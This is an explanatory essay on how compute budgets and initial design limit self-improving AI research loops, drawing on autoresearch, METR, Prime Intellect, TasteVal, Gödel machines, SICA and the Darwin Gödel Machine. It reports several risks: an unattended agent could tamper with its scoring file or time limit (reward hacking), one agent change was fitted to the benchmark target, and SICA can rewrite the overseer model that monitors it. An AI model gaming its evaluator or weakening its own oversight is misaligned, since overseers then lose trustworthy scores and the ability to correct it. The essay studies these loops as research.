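# Compute budgets and initial design as limits on self-improving AI loops

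## What is a self-improving loop, and what is left to limit it?

In a self-improving loop, an AI system repeatedly proposes a change to a program, tests it and keeps it if a score improves, and the changed program helps produce later AI systems or later changes. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) recounts I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently capable machine could design still better machines, amplifying intelligence with every round. For decades, people thought up the changes in such loops, wrote the code and read the results. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the output, can now do all of this unattended.

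On one view, the compute budget and the initial design still limit the loop once people stop taking part. The compute budget is the processor time, tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes) or money that the loop may use. The initial design is everything people fix before the loop starts, from its goal to its permissions on the machine where it runs.

### Autoresearch

The best-known recent example is *autoresearch*, released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla. Karpathy (2026) describes the idea as giving an agent a small but real set-up for training a language model and letting it experiment overnight on a single graphics processor (GPU).

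The loop has three important files. The agent edits train.py, which contains the small model, the training procedure and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights). People write program.md, a page of plain-language instructions to the agent. The third file, prepare.py, supplies the data, several constants and the function that scores each model, and nobody edits it while the loop runs.

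In each turn of the loop, the agent reads the current code, thinks of a change and writes it into train.py. It then trains the small model for five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up, and checks the score. The agent saves the new version and builds on it if the score has improved, and restores the old one if the score has worsened. After a crash, it attempts a few repairs and then drops the idea. According to a code walkthrough titled *karpathy/autoresearch*, the instructions also forbid the agent to stop or ask a person for input, although some press coverage mentions a rule for when it should quit. Autoresearch therefore has a strict time budget for each run but none for the whole loop, which continues until somebody interrupts it or the machine becomes unavailable.

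The score is validation bits per byte, and lower is better. The small model reads text that it did not train on and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The less probability it gave to the token that really came, the larger the penalty, known as cross-entropy. The scoring function adds up the penalties and converts them:

bits per byte = total cross-entropy ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

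Dividing by ln 2 converts natural-logarithm units to bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the score independent of how the model splits text into tokens, since a model with a larger vocabulary makes fewer but harder predictions. The agent can therefore make large changes to the model's design and still compare it fairly with earlier versions.

At five minutes a run, the loop completes about 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight. VentureBeat reported that in one overnight session the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, an improvement of just under 3%. Most attempts fail. A progress chart from the project, reproduced on the investor site Garry's List, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes, including a halved batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates), a slightly deeper network and a higher learning rate for one group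 of weights.

The result that drew most attention came from a longer session, in which the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements that together cut the training time of a larger model by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy's own notes to the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, the parent project, support this. The leaderboard records how long eight high-end GPUs need to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 tests. On March 9, 2026, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and Karpathy attributes all the improvements behind that record to autonomous research. The loop had tuned a 12-layer model, and the changes carried over to one with 24 layers.

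The headline number needs two qualifications. It came from a private version of autoresearch, whose settings evidently differed from the public version's, since at the public rate of 12 runs an hour a single GPU would finish only 576 runs in two days. Also, although the search ran unattended, a person turned its findings into a record. Karpathy chose how far to shorten the final training run, trained the model five times to confirm that the average cleared the threshold, and did not shorten the run further because a second measure left less margin.

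### Tuning or research?

Critics answered that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML (automated machine learning), which Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to choose data, model designs and settings by running many trials. AutoML systems mostly use random variation or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try next. Karpathy replied, in posts that Kahn quotes, that older methods for searching over model designs were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

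Both sides have a point, because Karpathy is describing what the agent may do and the critics are describing what it mostly did. The agent does differ from AutoML, since a conventional tuner adjusts a list of settings that somebody drew up, while this agent can replace whole parts of the model. But the otherwise admiring *karpathy/autoresearch* walkthrough calls the exercise "a glorified hyperparameter tuning run" (hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a designer picks before training), and the kept changes on the chart fit that description well. The range of changes the agent tries seems to depend on its instructions. In a second round, Karpathy rewrote program.md, the page of text that instructs the agent, to point it to a related project for inspiration. By Karpathy's account, the agent then added new components to the model's architecture, some of which helped,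 and the record fell again, to 1.65 hours.

### Three kinds of loop

In autoresearch, the agent reads and edits the code of a different, much smaller model, and the agent itself is exactly as capable after a night's run as before it. Press accounts sometimes described this as an AI rewriting itself, and VentureBeat incorrectly wrote that the agent reads "its own source code".

Distinguishing the agent's parts helps show what would have to change for the loop to count as self-improvement in the stronger sense. The base model is the trained language model that drives the agent; Karpathy suggests Claude or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, "or whatever you want". The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around the base model. The evaluator is outside the agent and is the program, benchmark or model that scores each proposed change, here the function in prepare.py.

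Autoresearch belongs to the loops that improve another program or model. Li and colleagues write this ordinary kind of optimization as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Omega(x_t; D_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current candidate (the latest version of train.py), $D_t$ is the space of permitted designs, and $\Omega$ is the search procedure that produces the next candidate. Of the three, only the candidate changes from round to round.

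A loop can also improve its own scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and working methods, is the clearest public case that Li and colleagues identify. For loops like this they write

$$S_{t+1} = \Psi(S_t, R_t, C_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the agent's present design, $R_t$ the feedback from its tests and $C_t$ the constraints, such as an isolated computing environment and human oversight. Now the thing that changes is also the thing that does the searching, so a good modification can make the next modification better. The base model usually stays frozen. Li and colleagues count such loops as genuine self-design anyway, because much of an agent's performance depends on how its scaffold manages tools, memory and checking.

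In the most ambitious loop, agents would improve the data, code and methods used to train the next base model, which would then drive the next generation of agents. Kahn notes that autoresearch "wasn't quite this". Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to build such a loop, in which swarms of agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger scales, while people contribute "on the edges". Karpathy calls the remaining work "just engineering", but acknowledges that the training code of a frontier model is far larger and more complex than 630 lines.

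One of these loops can easily become another. In autoresearch, a person edits program.md, and Karpathy remarks that one could obviously refine that file over time to find the instructions that yield the fastest progress. If an agent did that job too, a loop that tunes a small model would also be tuning its own scaffold. This would require no new technology, since the agent would only need permission to edit a text file.

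### Three uses of compute

"Compute" covers three different expenses, and autoresearch involves all of them on a small scale. Experiment compute is spent on trial runs that test ideas. A night of 100 five-minute runs uses a little over eight GPU-hours, which costs about $25 at the price of roughly $3 per GPU-hour given in *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). Inference compute is spent on running trained models, in this case the agent as it reads code and proposes edits. Whoever operates the loop pays for this separately, usually to the company that provides the agent. Training compute is spent on producing a model for use. A record-setting nanochat run of 1.80 hours on eight GPUs takes 14.4 GPU-hours and costs about $43, so the loop's 11% saving is about $5 each time anyone trains the model.

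The sums are trivial at this scale, but the distinction still matters because a shortage of one kind of compute can limit a loop even when the others are plentiful. For example, adding a thousand agents helps little if they all have to wait for the same GPU.

### The claim at full strength

Karpathy's stated goal was research progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement". In a later interview, reported by The Decoder, he gave the general advice that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". If somebody succeeds, what is left to slow the loop down?

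The argument that only compute and initial design limit the loop rests on what each turn requires: a proposal, a trial and a verdict. The proposal uses inference compute, the trial uses experiment compute, and the verdict uses almost nothing because a rule written in advance delivers it. No step waits for a person, so a larger budget means more turns. If no number of turns would find some improvement, the reason must lie in something people set at the outset: the goal, the evaluator, the editable files, the base model, the instructions or the permissions. On this argument, anyone who wants to predict or limit how far the loop will go needs to consider only the compute budget and these initial choices.

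This argument is attractive partly because it is almost true by definition. If "initial design" means everything except compute, no experiment could count against it. The argument is informative only if it includes three further claims: loosening either limit would change the outcome, no other important limit binds first, and the limits stay where people set them while the loop runs. Any of the three could be false even if the other two are true.

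Checking them requires a finer sorting than "compute" and "design".

| Kind of limit | What it covers | In autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Processor time, tokens, money, hours on the clock | One GPU and five minutes a run, with no total |
| Goal and evaluator | What counts as better, and what measures it | Lower validation bits per byte, computed in prepare.py |
| Search space | The changes the loop is able and allowed to make | Anything in train.py; not the data or the scoring |
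| Permissions | What the agent may touch, run or connect to | Mostly written instructions |
| Limits nobody chose | Noise, hardware, the base model's blind spots, the difficulty of the problem | Few of the 700 experiments yielded a gain |

The rows of the table overlap. The five-minute cap limits resources, but it also helps define the goal, since the agent is looking for whatever trains best in five minutes on that particular machine. One kept change on the chart, the halved batch size, is labeled "more steps" because smaller batches let the model fit more updates into the time. An idea that needs an hour of training to show a benefit will look like a failure. Karpathy acknowledges that the cap also makes it impossible to compare results from different hardware.

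The search space has already mattered in nanochat. Just before the loop set its record, people cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching datasets, a reduction of about 27%, compared with the loop's 11%. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before an outside contributor found the one that worked. An agent under the public rules of autoresearch could not have made that discovery with any amount of compute, because the dataset is specified in the file it may not edit.

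The time limit and scoring function are in a file that the agent is instructed not to edit. The *karpathy/autoresearch* walkthrough points out that nothing technical prevents the agent from deleting the time limit or tampering with the scoring function, and Karpathy's set-up guide recommends running the agent with "all permissions" disabled, which in context means turning off the coding tool's requests for approval. The walkthrough concludes that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard, at least with this set-up and with Claude, but that is an observation about how one agent behaved. Locking the file would have added a technical barrier. Whether an agent under pressure to lower its score will obey a written instruction (the problem of reward hacking) is an empirical question.

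Noise in the score also limits a loop, though nobody designs it in. Karpathy ran the same nanochat training command seven times with identical code and got seven different scores on the GPT-2 test battery, from 0.251 to 0.268. Four runs passed the 0.2565 mark and three failed. Bits per byte is a steadier measure, so it is a better guide for a loop that keeps or discards each change after a single run. But any score has some noise, and once the remaining improvements are smaller than the noise, a loop that relies on single runs will start to keep changes that do nothing and discard ones that work. Extra compute can be used for repeat runs, but that leaves less for trying new ideas each night.

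## What does more spending buy an unattended loop?

Autoresearch has no total budget, so whoever runs it can always pay for another night. Whether another night is worth the money depends on what limits the loop. If the loop is slow only because it fits about 100 trials into a night, more money will speed it up. But if the agent has already found most of what it can find, more money will mainly pay for failed trials, because the limit is the base model or the problem itself.

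### The human price of a 1% speedup

In July 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a way to tell these cases apart. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones. Finding the horizon requires plotting improvement against dollars spent for both the agent and people. The agent's spending covers its tokens and the GPU time for its experiments.

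METR drew these curves for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest separate from nanochat's leaderboard. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s (Nvidia's data-center GPUs) until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, and the shortest time wins. They can change the training recipe but not the hardware or the target. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

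Nobody had logged the hours behind those records, so METR estimated them in two ways. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who remembered spending about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speedup, or roughly 14 hours per percentage point. It also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the effort. This gave about 10 hours per point, but the model's estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. The result is about 16 hours for a 1% speedup, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounds this to $2,500.

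A single price for each 1% gain makes sense only if each gain takes about the same amount of labor, as it did while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The contributors said that improvements in their tools and intuitions offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR doubts that this balance would last over a wider range.

The $2,500 estimate is probably too low. It excludes the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some records. It also excludes about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on background thinking and conversation over the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, that time would add nearly 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours of direct work that an average record in the interviews took.

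### What $10,000 bought

METR's agents started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. METR ran six models for up to five days and $10,000 each, with continuous access to four machines with eight H100s each. Its software prompted the agents to continue, because agents often declare a job finished before trying very hard.

Afterwards METR re-ran every solution with claimed progress at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which puts their horizons at zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a real speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with about 1.5% and $3,300.

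Even these gains shrank when the speedrun's maintainer reviewed the main changes. The maintainer considered about 70% of them good enough to merge and called GPT-5.5's faster data loader, which the agent found by studying how long each training step took, the "coolest one". But the maintainer described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs", less useful for other models than the changes people tend to contribute. One rejected change stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, a trick fitted to this specific target.

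METR estimates that the mergeable changes supplied about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, or speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. At METR's rate, human contributors would have delivered the same speedups for about $2,250 and $1,250.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. By contrast, one human contributor set 18 records on about $3,000 of GPU time, mostly running one trial at a time on a single GPU. One of the two human contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient because agents with 32 GPUs always available had little reason to be selective about trials. A better scaffold would reach the same speedup for less money, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum speedup, which matters more here.

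The dollar horizon itself is a shaky number, because it depends heavily on what a human 1% costs:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the assumed price gives the speedup at which the agent and the human match. For Opus 4.8 this is 0.12% in the first row, 1.32% in the second and 1.44% in the third. Between the last two rows the human price quadruples and the horizon more than quadruples, but the speedup hardly changes because the agent's curve is almost flat by then. The $14,400 horizon exceeds the $10,000 budget of a run, so it also depends on an assumption about how the agent would have progressed beyond that budget. An error in METR's figure for human labor would therefore change the horizons but barely affect the ceiling of 1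 to 1.5%.

For the newer models, each doubling of spending continued to add a roughly similar amount of speed, even when spending reached thousands of dollars. Each further gain of the same size therefore cost about as much as all the spending before it.

Other features of the test could make the agents look weaker or stronger than they are. The 78th record already included some work by AI agents, which left less for METR's agents to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on NanoGPT, and such training would inflate the results. METR also tested agents working alone, while in much real research people work with agents. The models are no longer new, and The Decoder pointed out that the study does not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

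### Low apples and high apples

If an agent beats a human with $1,000, why not run it ten times and get ten times the gain? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree, slowly. The agent picks fast and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. In their equation,

$$\text{apples left} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

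$\lambda$ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the sums spent on people and on agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick. The second counts the high apples, which only people can pick, so agent spending does not appear in it.

Suppose an agent can reach only the low apples on a tree, which are half of the total, and each run picks 90% of the low apples that remain. The first run picks 45% of all the apples on the tree, the second picks 4.5%, and the third picks 0.45%. Spending more on further runs brings the total closer to 50% but never past it.

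The model also gives a rule for when to stop paying for agents. A sensible buyer spends on them until the next dollar would find as many apples in the hands of a person. If agents are the better buy at the outset, that point comes at the level of agent spending $\bar{x}_A$ for which

$$e^{-r_A \bar{x}_A} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{r_H}{r_A - r_H}$$

The left side is the share of the available low apples that the agents leave unpicked. If half the apples are low and agents pick ten times as fast per dollar, this share is one-ninth, so the buyer should switch to people once agents have picked eight-ninths of the low apples. The formula does not include the total budget, so a laboratory with ten times as much money as its rival should spend no more than the rival on agents for this problem, as long as both can afford $\bar{x}_A$.

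Raising the ceiling requires a taller agent. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect unattended agents to produce a one-time jump with each generation of models, although frequent releases would make the jumps look like a smooth climb. When the tree is AI research, the apples help make the next agent taller. In the simplest version, progress sustains itself if $f(\lambda)\beta > 1$, where $f(\lambda)$ is the density of apples at the agent's current height and $\beta$ is the height that each harvested apple adds. They offer this part only as a proof of concept.

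The speedrun results fit this pattern well. Two records credited to AI systems gave speedups of about 1.2%, from replacing slow Python loops, and 0.9%, from combining two GPU operations. Muon, an optimizer that people invented during the contest, cut training time by 21% and has since been used to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But the model and METR's study share authors, and the study's design was partly based on the model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

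The picture also omits the cost of experiments, and it assumes that one discovery never makes another easier, although Cunningham and Shetty accept that human discoveries open up new work for agents. It defines a "low" apple only as one the agent can pick. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of how high agents could reach in March 2026 range from about a week of professional labor to about a month.

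A small commercial test shows a similar early plateau outside model training. In *Can Claude Code in a loop improve a production enterprise AI agent*, Jeremy Tian ran three automatic optimizers on the configuration of an AI agent that a business was already using. The goal was to raise precision (the share of the agent's positive answers that are right) without letting recall (the share of the actual positive cases that it catches) fall below a set minimum. Precision started at 0.734. Claude Code in a plain loop raised it to 0.818, autoresearch to 0.843, and AutoAgent, another open-source tool, to 0.877.

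The whole exercise cost about $67,000, and all three optimizers found their best solutions very early. Tian concludes that such tools make the easy improvements and then "cap out quite quickly". This is weaker evidence than METR's because Tian's group develops rival methods for optimizing agents, Claude Code started later and ran more slowly than the others, and Tian does not name the model versions. Precision also cannot exceed 1, and AutoAgent achieved more than half of the possible improvement, so some flattening was inevitable.

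### Loops that kept climbing

Results from newer models on long runs are less discouraging. In the spring of 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work for two weeks on the speedrun's optimizer track, a separate branch that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. The models made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 GPU-hours and beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps by 60, or 2% (Prime Intellect, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026).

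A larger experiment followed, which Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes: 153 unattended runs by 18 models, each run with eight H200s (a later Nvidia GPU) and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim stood at 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists what each model had achieved after one day and by the end:

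| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap to the human record on the first day and another 41% over the rest of the run. Returns fell, since the second 41% took almost eight times as long, but stopping after a day would have missed half the gain. By contrast, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gained only eight steps from another 2.7 days. The short runs near the bottom of the table are harder to interpret, because Prime Intellect usually started several runs per model and extended only the promising ones.

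Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% in METR's test and cut the steps by 8% in Prime Intellect's. The tests used different measures, but they also had different starting points. METR began from code that people had been speeding up for almost two years, whereas Prime Intellect began well short of the known record. The apple-picking model implies that the same agent will look much stronger when others have not already found the easy improvements.

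Almost all the models found the same successful ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The best models stood out by how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single unlucky trial or mistook their own crashes for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs. Opus 5 retested a setting, found that it mattered under the new recipe, and set a record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began trying pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helped together.

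How far a loop can get may therefore not be fixed. A patient agent can gain more from a long budget because its old results remain useful, while a careless one keeps spending compute on trials that teach it nothing. Luck also makes runs by the same model differ a good deal, so starting several and continuing the best one helps, even if it does not multiply the gain.

The two Prime Intellect experiments also suggest that a better model can improve results more than a larger compute budget. Fable 5 used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. This was an eighth of what the spring experiment used, yet Fable 5 finished about 200 steps lower. The comparison favors Fable 5 because it counts only that model's best run. A model without internet access can also still use what it remembers from training. METR had to set aside some earlier speedrun runs after Opus 4.7 recalled later records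 by name and applied them.

### Doubling efficiency every three months

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how quickly better models get more from a fixed compute budget. It uses eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, which were kept unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each attempt may use one H100 for 40 hours, running one experiment at a time, and the tested model's tokens do not count toward that limit.

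Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to direct the same coding agent under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the experiment compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The frontier multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

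The quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly the model reached it, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months across the whole period with no significant sign of acceleration. Opus 5.5's final improvement over a deliberately naive solution was only 14% larger than that of the best experts.

The two trends are compatible, and together they allow a rough estimate of the return on more spending. By construction, doubling a model's efficiency has the same effect as doubling its GPU time. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.3, while the final result improved by about 60%. This suggests that an eightfold increase in experiment compute would have produced roughly the same improvement. More experiment compute therefore still improves results on these tasks, but with steeply diminishing returns.

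Newer models make better use of a long budget. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their result, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Spending more on thinking might also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with experiments, and the total cost rose by 53%, but the interval for the efficiency estimate includes no gain.

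On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against dollars, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the humans at lower cost throughout. The curves never crossed, so Opus 5.5 had no well-defined expenditure horizon on those tasks. METR had foreseen this possibility and wrote that if it held across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

This makes METR's horizons a poor guide to current models, but it hardly overturns METR's result for the models METR tested. On TasteVal, GPT-5.5 scored 0.47 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, both below the human experts. A win on TasteVal is also easier than a win on the speedrun, because the TasteVal tasks were new and nobody had spent two years working on them.

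The limit of 40 GPU-hours also matters. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component that was not already in the literature. The human submissions had none either: 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. If the harder improvements are inventions like Muon, neither side produced one in 40 GPU-hours, so the test cannot show which side would have found more.

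All eight tasks also have a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, but it is large enough to be a reason not to apply the trend to research that lacks such a score.

### When the budget binds

The experiments differ in which models they covered and in how much their predecessors had left to find.

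| Experiment | Strongest models covered | Starting point | Value of late spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | Code refined over almost two years | Small |
| Tian | Versions not named | An agent already in business use | Very small |
| Prime Intellect | Fable 5, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | A tuned recipe well short of the record | Substantial for the best models |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | New tasks | Positive but falling |

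A budget limits a loop when the agent can still find improvements worth more than they cost. That was true of Fable 5 after its first day on the optimizer track. It was much less true of Opus 4.8 on METR's heavily worked code, where the limit was what the base model could think of and test well. The base model is part of the initial design, so this case still fits the view that compute and design set the limits. But it means more spending may achieve little in a stalled loop until somebody also changes the model.

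The amount of compute each trial needs also matters. Ideas were the bottleneck for the speedrun's contributors partly because a training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that the benefits of some changes to frontier model training may be visible only after millions of dollars of compute. On such problems, even a very inventive agent could exhaust its budget after a handful of trials.

The three-month doubling makes a fixed compute budget a weaker limit over time. On tasks like TasteVal's, the best available model gets as much from 40 GPU-hours as the best model three months earlier got from 80. If that pace held for a year, the same cap would be equivalent to 16 times as much experiment compute at the start of the year.

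## What can the loop not change about itself?

The loops in those experiments worked on other programs, not on the agent that drove them. Loops that rewrite their own scaffolds remove part of that limit. How far they get depends on which parts people let them edit and on the rule for keeping a rewrite. The strictest such rule comes from a theoretical design more than twenty years old.

### Proof before change

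A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine two components to start with. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the goal. The goal is a utility function that adds up expected future rewards:

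$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\,\Big|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present, and $T$ is the end of the machine's lifetime. $E_\mu$ is the expected value under the probabilities $\mu$ that govern how the environment responds.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them, and it carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

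$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof of the inequality therefore also shows that waiting would not be better, which is why Schmidhuber calls every such rewrite globally optimal.

This loop is the least restricted of all in what it can change about itself. It can replace even its own proof searcher, and only hardware features, such as the clock, are beyond its control, but its acceptance rule makes it impractical.

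The limit is partly logical, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Even with unlimited compute, a machine that requires proof would therefore have to pass up some good rewrites. Schmidhuber is not worried, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof, on the evidence of trials.

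The time the search takes is a larger obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs and gives each program $w$ a share of the running time in proportion to its prior probability, for instance $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$, where $K$ is the number of available instructions and $l(w)$ is the length of the program. If the right program needs $f$ steps, the whole search needs on the order of $f/P(w)$. With ten instructions and a program 20 instructions long, that is $10^{20}$ times $f$. A computer that executes a billion steps a second would need about 3,000 years for every step of the successful program. The machine may replace this searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher first has to find the proof that justifies the replacement.

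There are also no suitable axioms for proving that a change to an agent built on a language model will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse an agent whose model was trained with a different one, so the practical course is to add the tool and see whether it helps.

### A benchmark in place of a proof

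Two coding agents from 2025 rewrite their own scaffolds while their base models stay frozen, and a benchmark scores each new version. The agents differ mainly in how they choose which version makes the next edit.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, always gives the job to the best version so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, define "best" by a utility function:

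$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

The loop cannot change its utility function, which trades off benchmark score, dollar cost and running time per problem. Ten percentage points of accuracy are worth as much as saving $2 or one minute per problem, and a version that runs out of time on a problem loses half its utility there. The loop can rewrite almost everything else, including the overseer, a second language model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds and can cancel its work.

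Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. They tested it on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people have confirmed are solvable. Its score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in round 14 and ended at 51%. The rise was uneven and did not speed up. The score had already reached 47% in round 9, but it fell to 27% in round 13. With only 50 problems, chance alone can easily move a score by seven points.

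SICA cancels any attempt after five minutes, and its first version edited slowly because it could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit probably lowered the starting score and that much of the early improvement came from faster editing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids relying on the current best version. It keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, and any of them may become the parent of the next. The probability of choosing version $i$ is proportional to

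$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its benchmark score and $n_i$ the number of working children it already has. A version that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. A version that scores only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the loop is slightly more likely to try the weaker one. The idea is that a mediocre version may contain a feature that pays off later. In the main run, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent.

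After 80 rounds, the agent had improved from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, it went from 14% to 38%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran controls that show which parts of the design were responsible:

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
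| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest version kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit include its archive and its rule for choosing parents, both of which people designed. The full loop gained 30 points on SWE-bench, compared with 19 when the original agent made every edit and only three without the archive. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents make better edits, therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the archive mattered more. A loop with a worse design would have gained little from its compute.

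The share credited to self-improvement may be too high, because the runs had the same number of rounds but different budgets. The full version took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the fixed-editor control and the no-archive control cost about $10,000 each. The fixed-editor control's progress had slowed early, so another $12,000 might not have helped it much, but the experiment didn't test this.

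There is more direct evidence that the agent became better at editing itself. In the full version, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. A better editor wastes fewer rounds on broken agents, which is an advantage over a fixed editor but does not mean that improvement accelerates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

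### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the process that proposes its edits. Before each edit, a separate model (OpenAI's o1) reads the record of a failed task and, following a prompt that people wrote, proposes what the agent should change about itself. The agent then implements the proposal, and it can become better at doing so.

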